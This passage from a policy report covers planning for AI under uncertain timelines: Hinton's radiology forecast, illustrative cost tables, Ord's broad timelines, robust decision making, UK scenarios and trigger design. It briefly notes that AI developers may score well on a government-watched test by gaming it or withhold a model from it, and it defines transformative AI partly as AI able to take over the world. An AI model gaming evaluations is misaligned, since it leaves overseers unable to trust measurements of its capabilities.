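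There weren't "plenty of radiologists already", or at least not for long. Researchers expect the supply to grow by about another quarter by 2055, but they also expect the shortage to continue. Their forecast deserves some suspicion too, because any thirty-year forecast of the demand for radiologists depends on assumptions about AI.

Hospitals do use AI to read scans. American regulators had approved several hundred radiology products by 2025, but Mousa found that most of them look for a single condition in one type of image. A radiologist might need one product to check a chest scan for lung nodules and another to check it for broken ribs, and would have to switch between dozens to cover even a modest part of a day's work. Developers also need new approval when they retrain a model, so products in clinics can lag well behind the best AI in laboratories. Mousa's description dates from 2025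 and may already understate what the newest systems can do.

### How Hinton explains the mistake

In May 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*.

He was more critical of himself a year later. In a June interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he says he had misunderstood the job. He had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who "didn't particularly like people" and only interpreted scans. He had also assumed that the number of scans was fixed, but cheaper reading leads hospitals to order more.

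Gans estimates that diagnosis takes only about a third of a radiologist's time. The rest goes to supervising scans, talking to other doctors and teaching. If AI did all the diagnosis, 67 radiologists could do the remaining work of 100. But if hospitals then ordered 50% more scans, and the remaining work grew at the same rate, they would need all 100 again.

Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but says he was "way early". That part of his forecast may yet come true, though later than he predicted. He no longer claims to know whether there will be more or fewer radiologists. His forecast that no new radiologists would be needed was wrong about more than timing, because AI has so far helped radiologists do more work instead of replacing them.

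Gans argues that because radiologists looked like the workers most at risk, their continued employment should make people more confident that AI won't displace others. But he treats a result from 2025 as final. That result is also weak evidence about jobs with less variety, or where demand won't grow much when the work gets cheaper. Hinton puts call centres in that group and expects AI to replace all of their staff, though this time he gave no date.

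### Whether the remark did any harm

Hinton's advice would have done great harm if hospitals had followed it. At 1,208 training posts a year, a five-year halt would have left the United States with about 6,000 fewer radiologists, equal to a sixth of its 2023 workforce. Restarting training in 2021 would not have helped quickly, because a new American doctor needs about five more years to qualify in radiology. But hospitals kept training radiologists, apparently because they had scans waiting and nobody else to read them.

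Hinton's remark could still have put students off radiology. In a survey of 484 British medical students, published by Sit and colleagues in 2020, 49% said AI made them less likely to consider the field. In The New Republic, a doctor who was at college in 2016 and later became a radiologist calls Hinton's words "consequential". This is weak evidence of harm, because students can say in a survey that AI has put them off without acting on it, and many of them would never have chosen radiology anyway. The record number of posts doesn't settle the question either, since it shows how many trainees hospitals wanted, not how many good students had gone elsewhere.

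Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that Hinton has since said he underestimated the time by about a factor of three. That would move his date from 2021 to 2031, when an American doctor who began radiology training in 2026 will finish.

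## How to plan when the date is unknown

A planner can compare how much each response would cost and how long it would take to reverse before anyone knows whether a forecast is right. Britain's early legal review for driverless cars was cheap, while a halt to radiology training would have taken years to undo.

### The cost of preparing too early or too late

Suppose a government fears that AI could suddenly put large numbers of office workers out of a job. It could spend £2 billion now on a full support scheme that would prevent the damage. Without the scheme, the shock would cost £20 billion. Call the chance of a shock during the planning period p.

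Preparing now costs £2 billion whether or not a shock comes. Waiting costs £20 billion if a shock comes and nothing otherwise, so preparing is cheaper on average if the probability of a shock is above 10%.

The government could also prepare in stages. It would spend £0.3 billion now on drafting the rules, testing the payment system and watching the labour market. If the shock came, it would spend another £2 billion to finish the scheme and would suffer £4 billion of damage in the meantime. The average cost of this plan is £(0.3 + 6p) billion. The table gives average costs in billions of pounds.

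| Chance of a shock | Wait | Prepare in stages | Prepare fully now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 0.36 | 2 |
| 5% | 1 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 10% | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |
| 20% | 4 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 30% | 6 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 50% | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

Staging costs less than waiting when 0.3 + 6p is below 20p, which means p is above about 2%. It costs less than full preparation when 0.3 + 6p is below 2, which means p is below about 28%. With these costs, an official who puts the chance at 5% and one who puts it at 25% should choose the same plan, even though they disagree a great deal about AI.

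A longer planning period raises p, the probability that the transformation happens within it. A 5% chance each year gives about a 23% chance over five years and 34% over eight. The eight-year figure would be enough to justify full preparation, but the support scheme would have to stay useful for all eight years. An AI course written in 2027 probably wouldn't, and a government that rewrote it every two years would pay for it four times.

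### Late warnings and decisions that cannot be undone

The staged plan works only if the government notices the shock early enough to finish the scheme. Suppose it has a 50% chance of doing so, and otherwise suffers the full £20 billion loss. The average cost of staging rises to 0.3 + 13p, and staging is the cheapest choice only when p is between about 4% and 13%. If the chance of a timely warning is below about 21%, staging is never the cheapest choice.

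Preparation that the government can't reverse has the opposite effect. The table assumes that a government which prepares for a shock that never comes loses only its £2 billion. If the preparation also did £3 billion of lasting harm, for example by closing training courses for jobs that people still needed, staging would be cheapest up to about 52%. If the government could recover half of the £2 billion by moving staff and equipment to other work, full preparation would be cheapest from 14%.

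These two effects are why one date shouldn't govern every decision. The hacking ability of AI models is rising fast, and better cyber defences are useful even if progress stops, so there is a good case for funding them now. Dismissing clerks, however, is hard to reverse, and a department can first watch how well an AI system handles real cases.

### Planning on a spread of dates

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues against planning around any single date, early or late. He recommends considering a wide range of dates for "transformative AI", which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, but his 80% range runs from three to 100 years.

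Ord's main reason is that well-informed people disagree, so someone with a narrow forecast has to assume that most of the others are wrong. Many of those people also have broad forecasts. Kokotajlo, of *AI 2027*, thinks 2028 is the most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive work, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will arrive by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

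Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast into American presidential terms. It implies a 28% chance during the current term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later. The next term is the most likely, but an official who planned only for that one would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

Under the invented costs, neither Ord nor Kokotajlo has a good reason to wait, although their medians are eight years apart. Ord sees about a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years, while Kokotajlo's median implies about a 50% chance of his version by the end of 2030. If its arrival caused the shock, Ord should prepare in stages, at an average cost of £1.5 billion, and Kokotajlo should prepare fully, at £2 billion. Compared with these plans, swapping would cost Ord £0.5 billion more and Kokotajlo £1.3 billion more, while waiting would cost Ord £2.5 billion more and Kokotajlo £8 billion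 more.

Ord expects ministers to make two mistakes when they hear that the date is uncertain. One is to pick whichever credible date suits them. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait until the experts agree, which Ord thinks probably won't happen until the change has begun and only crude responses are left.

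He also defends slow projects. A book takes about five years to have much influence, so on his forecast it has a 20% chance of coming too late and keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. The same calculation applies to a research institute or a new training route that takes five years. But a plan for 2035 should depend less on today's companies and politicians. By then, for example, American export controls may have given China 13 years to build up its own chip industry.

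### The case for concentrating on early dates

Spreading effort across many possible dates could leave too little for the most urgent one. If a shock comes in two years, nobody will have time to correct a weak plan, but if it comes in 15, later governments can do much of the work and will know more about AI by then.

Suppose a ministry has ten specialists and sees a 20% chance of a shock within five years and an 80% chance of a later one. If it assigned them in proportion to those chances, two would work on the early shock. But it should assign more than two to the early shock now, because in 2030 it can still recruit people for the later shock, while it will be too late to add them for the early one.

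Ord accepts much of this. He wants governments to give early dates more weight than their probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for them. He also says work on AI safety and governance counts for more now because so few people are doing it. But he disagrees about how far to go. He thinks most governments prepare too little for early dates, while specialists in AI risk may be focusing on them too much and neglecting work that takes five years or more. That seems right for a government, which can afford to do both, but it is less helpful to a small charity that has to choose.

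### Whether policy should depend on dates at all

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think debating dates is a distraction. They argue the risk of catastrophe is already too high, so a pause makes sense whether the danger is two years away or ten. They say a policy that has to change with every new forecast is too fragile. They also complain that people drop good projects that would produce results in 2029 to look for faster ones, and end up with something worse.

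Some measures don't need a date. Testing models for hacking ability is worth doing in 2027 whether or not people expect AI to transform society by 2030. But the drawbacks of most policies, including a pause in AI development, depend on timing. A two-year pause just before a dangerous advance would give up two years of benefits from AI. A pause that began 15 years too early could give up 15 years of new medicines and cheaper services, or collapse before it was needed. Some people who worry about AI risk also argue that forecasts help persuade officials who have not yet thought about the subject. And a finance minister needs some view of timing to decide what to fund first.

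### Robust decision making

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed a method called robust decision making in the early 2000s for problems where experts can't agree on the odds. Planners who use it look for a plan that does acceptably well in many possible futures, even if another plan would be better in the most likely one. It works as follows:

1. The planners choose some plans and decide what result would count as a failure.
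2. They list the assumptions that could be wrong and combine different values of each, often making thousands of futures.
3. They calculate how each plan performs in every future.
4. They look for the conditions that the failures have in common.
5. They change the plan to deal with those conditions and test it again.

The US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages dams in the western states, used this method with RAND in its 2012 study of the Colorado River. The river supplies nearly 40 million people, and nobody knew how much climate change would reduce its flow. The analysts tested the existing system against thousands of combinations of flow and demand and identified the droughts in which it would fail. They then tested packages of new measures and found that saving water in towns and on farms helped in most of the difficult futures, so the states could start with conservation before they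 knew which climate forecast was right.

A small version of the same exercise, using the invented job shock, shows where the staged plan is weak. Costs are again in billions of pounds.

| Plan | No shock | Shock with warning | Shock without warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Prepare in stages | 0.3 | 6.3 | 20.3 |
| Prepare fully now | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the government counts any cost above £7 billion as a failure, staging fails only when there is no warning. The obvious fix is to build whatever takes longest, perhaps the payment system, in the first stage. That might raise the initial cost from £0.3 billion to £0.8 billion, but it would shorten the time the government needs to react.

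The table also shows a limit of planning without probabilities. A cautious government might choose the plan whose worst result is least bad, which is full preparation at £2 billion. If it faced ten unrelated threats with the same costs and used the same rule for each, it would spend £20 billion. At some point it has to judge which threats are more likely.

### The British government's five AI scenarios

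The British government already has five scenarios for this kind of test, described in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). They differ in how fast AI improves, who controls it, how secure it is, how widely people use it, how many jobs it displaces and how far countries cooperate. In "Slow Burn", progress slows and AI adds little to the economy. In "Transformation Economy", AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks, many workers lose their jobs and much of the profit goes abroad. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and poses severe risks.

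The scenarios assume no action by the British government, so that departments can add their own policies and see what changes. The policy writer Sam Freedman gives a good candidate for such a test in *What's Plan B?* (2026). He says that a recent review of youth unemployment by the former minister Alan Milburn assumes plenty of jobs. Milburn acknowledges that AI could have a large effect but has no alternative plan if it does. In "Slow Burn", his assumption would probably hold. In "Transformation Economy", a scheme that prepared young people for work would fail because there would be too few vacancies, and ministers would need to consider creating jobs or supporting incomes.

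The Government Office for Science deliberately gives no likelihoods for its five scenarios, which keeps departments from planning only for the one rated most likely. But this doesn't help them divide a budget among the scenarios. A department could estimate rough probabilities itself and check whether its plan changes when it doubles or halves them.

Scenarios also go out of date. The office developed its first set in 2023 and published it in April 2025. The 2026 edition, published in June, cites a METR time horizon of 12 hours, which was out of date by November. The scenarios partly avoid this problem because they describe what AI can do in 2030 compared with people and don't track individual models.

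Other organisations have made similar sets of scenarios. CFG's *The future of AI* also has five, but one is a new "AI winter", a collapse of interest and investment like those that followed earlier disappointments. The British set has no future that bad for the industry, and a grid operator that has approved power lines for data centres should probably test its plans against one. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, summarises a workshop co-hosted by Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet.

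### Adaptive pathways

A plan that does well across many futures may still need to change as evidence arrives. Adaptive pathways are a way to plan those changes in advance. Planners work out when the current policy would stop being good enough and list what could replace it. They then count back from that point by each replacement's lead time to find the latest date for deciding on it. They also check which options each early step would close off.

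The Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the British government approved in 2012, is a well-known example. The agency had to protect London from tidal flooding for the rest of the century without knowing how fast the sea would rise. It chose to maintain and raise the existing defences, keep land available for later works, and monitor sea level and other indicators, rather than order a new barrier at once. The decision on what should replace or improve the Thames Barrier is due around 2040, early enough for the works to be ready by 2070. In its 2023 update, the agency brought forward the deadline for raising the river defences upstream of the barrier by 15 years, to 2050.

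A benefits office could use the same method for staff. Suppose it has 1,000 clerks, of whom 100 leave each year, and expects AI to do a fifth of their work by 2029. It could replace the clerks who leave in 2027 and 2028 with people on contracts that end in 2029, and test the AI on real claims before then. If the AI handled the claims reliably, the office could let the 200 contracts end without dismissing any permanent staff. If not, it could make the posts permanent. Temporary staff may cost more or leave sooner, but this would usually be cheaper than dismissing 200 experienced clerks and trying to hire them back.

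Sea level is easier to plan for than AI because it rises slowly and planners can measure it for decades before they have to decide. An AI plan would need reviews every few months, at least for security, and some options might no longer be available by the next review.

### Triggers and the people who have to act on them

A trigger is an observable event or measurement, agreed in advance, that sets off a prepared policy. It makes the government less dependent on what ministers happen to be thinking about. According to Freedman, Burnham told MPs in November 2026 that he "had to be persuaded to appoint an AI Minister in the Cabinet" and was now extremely relieved that he had. With an agreed trigger, the government could have responded without the prime minister first having to change his mind.

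American unemployment insurance has used triggers since the 1970s to extend benefits without a new law in each recession. Under the basic rule, a state pays up to 13 extra weeks of benefits when its rate of insured unemployment over 13 weeks reaches 5% and is at least 20% higher than in the same period of the previous two years. A trigger based on change, like the second condition, can switch off while the problem continues. After the 2008 financial crisis, unemployment stayed high for so long that it was no longer much higher than two years before, and many states were about to lose the extra weeks. Congress temporarily let them use the previous three years for the comparison.

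The British government is watching entry-level jobs but has not announced what change in them would trigger a policy response. In the parliamentary exchange between Fookes and Western, the minister didn't say what would count as a labour-market shock or how the government would respond to one. The government's AI taskforce, launched in July 2026 under the AI minister, could decide both.

The table suggests some triggers. The levels are only illustrations, and a department would have to test them on past data.

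| Measure | Possible trigger | What it would start | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon at 50% success | 160 hours, about a working month | Review of cyber defences and staffing plans | A new set of tasks can raise the figure without any new model, and office work is less tidy than the tests |
| Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI | A shortfall of 10 points in two independent sources | Opening of the job support scheme | High interest rates or a recession can cause the same shortfall |
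| Output per hour in insurance and accounting | Two points a year above trend for two years | Larger AI gains in the baseline forecast | Statisticians revise the figures, and gains may appear years after the technology |
| Reports of AI-assisted cyber-attacks | Double the previous quarter | Extra monitoring of public networks | Organisations may only be looking harder |

The measures suit different decisions. Productivity figures come too late to warn of job losses, but they are a good way to judge whether a finance ministry should start spending the gains from AI. Time horizons give early warning of what AI can do but little information about when firms will use it, so a trigger for hiring freezes should not depend on a time horizon alone. AI companies may also find ways to score well on a test that governments watch, or withhold a model from it.

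A ministry can reduce false alarms by combining several measures. Suppose it has three, each with a 10% chance of a false alarm in a given year and an 80% chance of detecting a real shock. If it acts only when at least two indicate a shock, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 3% and the chance of detection rises to about 90%, assuming the measures fail independently. A recession could set off two employment measures at once, so the ministry should choose measures with different weaknesses, such as payroll records and a survey of how firms use AI.

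The trigger also has to come early enough. A support scheme might take 18 months to open and be needed when youth unemployment reaches 15%. If unemployment is rising by one point every six months, the government has to start setting up the scheme at 12%. If the official figures are three months old, it has to start when they show 11.5%. The margin is much larger for something that grows exponentially. If the length of task that AI can do grows tenfold in a year, work on a defence that takes a year to build has to begin when models can do tasks a tenth as long as the ones it is meant to stop.

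Automatic triggers are best for cheap measures that are easy to stop. For expensive ones, the trigger could instead require ministers to publish a decision and their reasons within a month.

The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how British government works, addressed how to prepare for AI in December 2026. Its *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* is about how Burnham's government can deal with the risks of AI. In its podcast *Is Burnham ready for the rise of AI?*, Alex Hern of *The Economist* discusses what a prime minister can do to prepare for the next AI shock.

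### Questions for a minister who hears a dated claim

Suppose the head of an AI company tells the employment minister that AI will replace half of all call-centre workers within four years. Before anyone puts the claim in a speech, the minister's officials should ask for four things.

- **A definition.** "Replace" could mean that AI is able to answer the calls, that companies have bought it, or that employment has halved. The officials could ask what a visitor to an ordinary call centre would see.
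- **A probability.** If the executive won't give one, the officials can ask whether an even bet would be attractive. Someone who would refuse the bet doesn't really think the event is likely.
- **A due date and a measure.** "By 31 December 2030, in the official employment figures" is something that a later minister can check.
- **The speaker's record.** This should include the failed forecasts as well as the successful ones, and it should cover the same kind of claim. A good record on test scores is weak evidence about employment.

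Legg's forecast of "Minimal AGI" does fairly well on these questions, although the definition is his own. Musk's claim about "anything digital" does worse, because he gives no probability and has already missed a related date. Neither claim gives an employment minister a date for job losses.

The officials then have to turn the answers into a number for their own plan. If the executive says 60% and similar claims have come true about half as often as predicted, 30% is a reasonable start. If similar claims seem to have come true late rather than failed, the officials can keep the probability and move the date back. Todd's allowance for late forecasts would turn four years into as many as 12, if it holds for jobs as well as capability.

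Finally, the officials should check whether the number affects the decision. With the costs in the invented example, the staged plan is cheapest at both 10% and 25%, so the minister can stop arguing about which is right and pay for the first stage. At 30% the choice is very close, so it would be worth spending more time estimating how much warning the government is likely to get.
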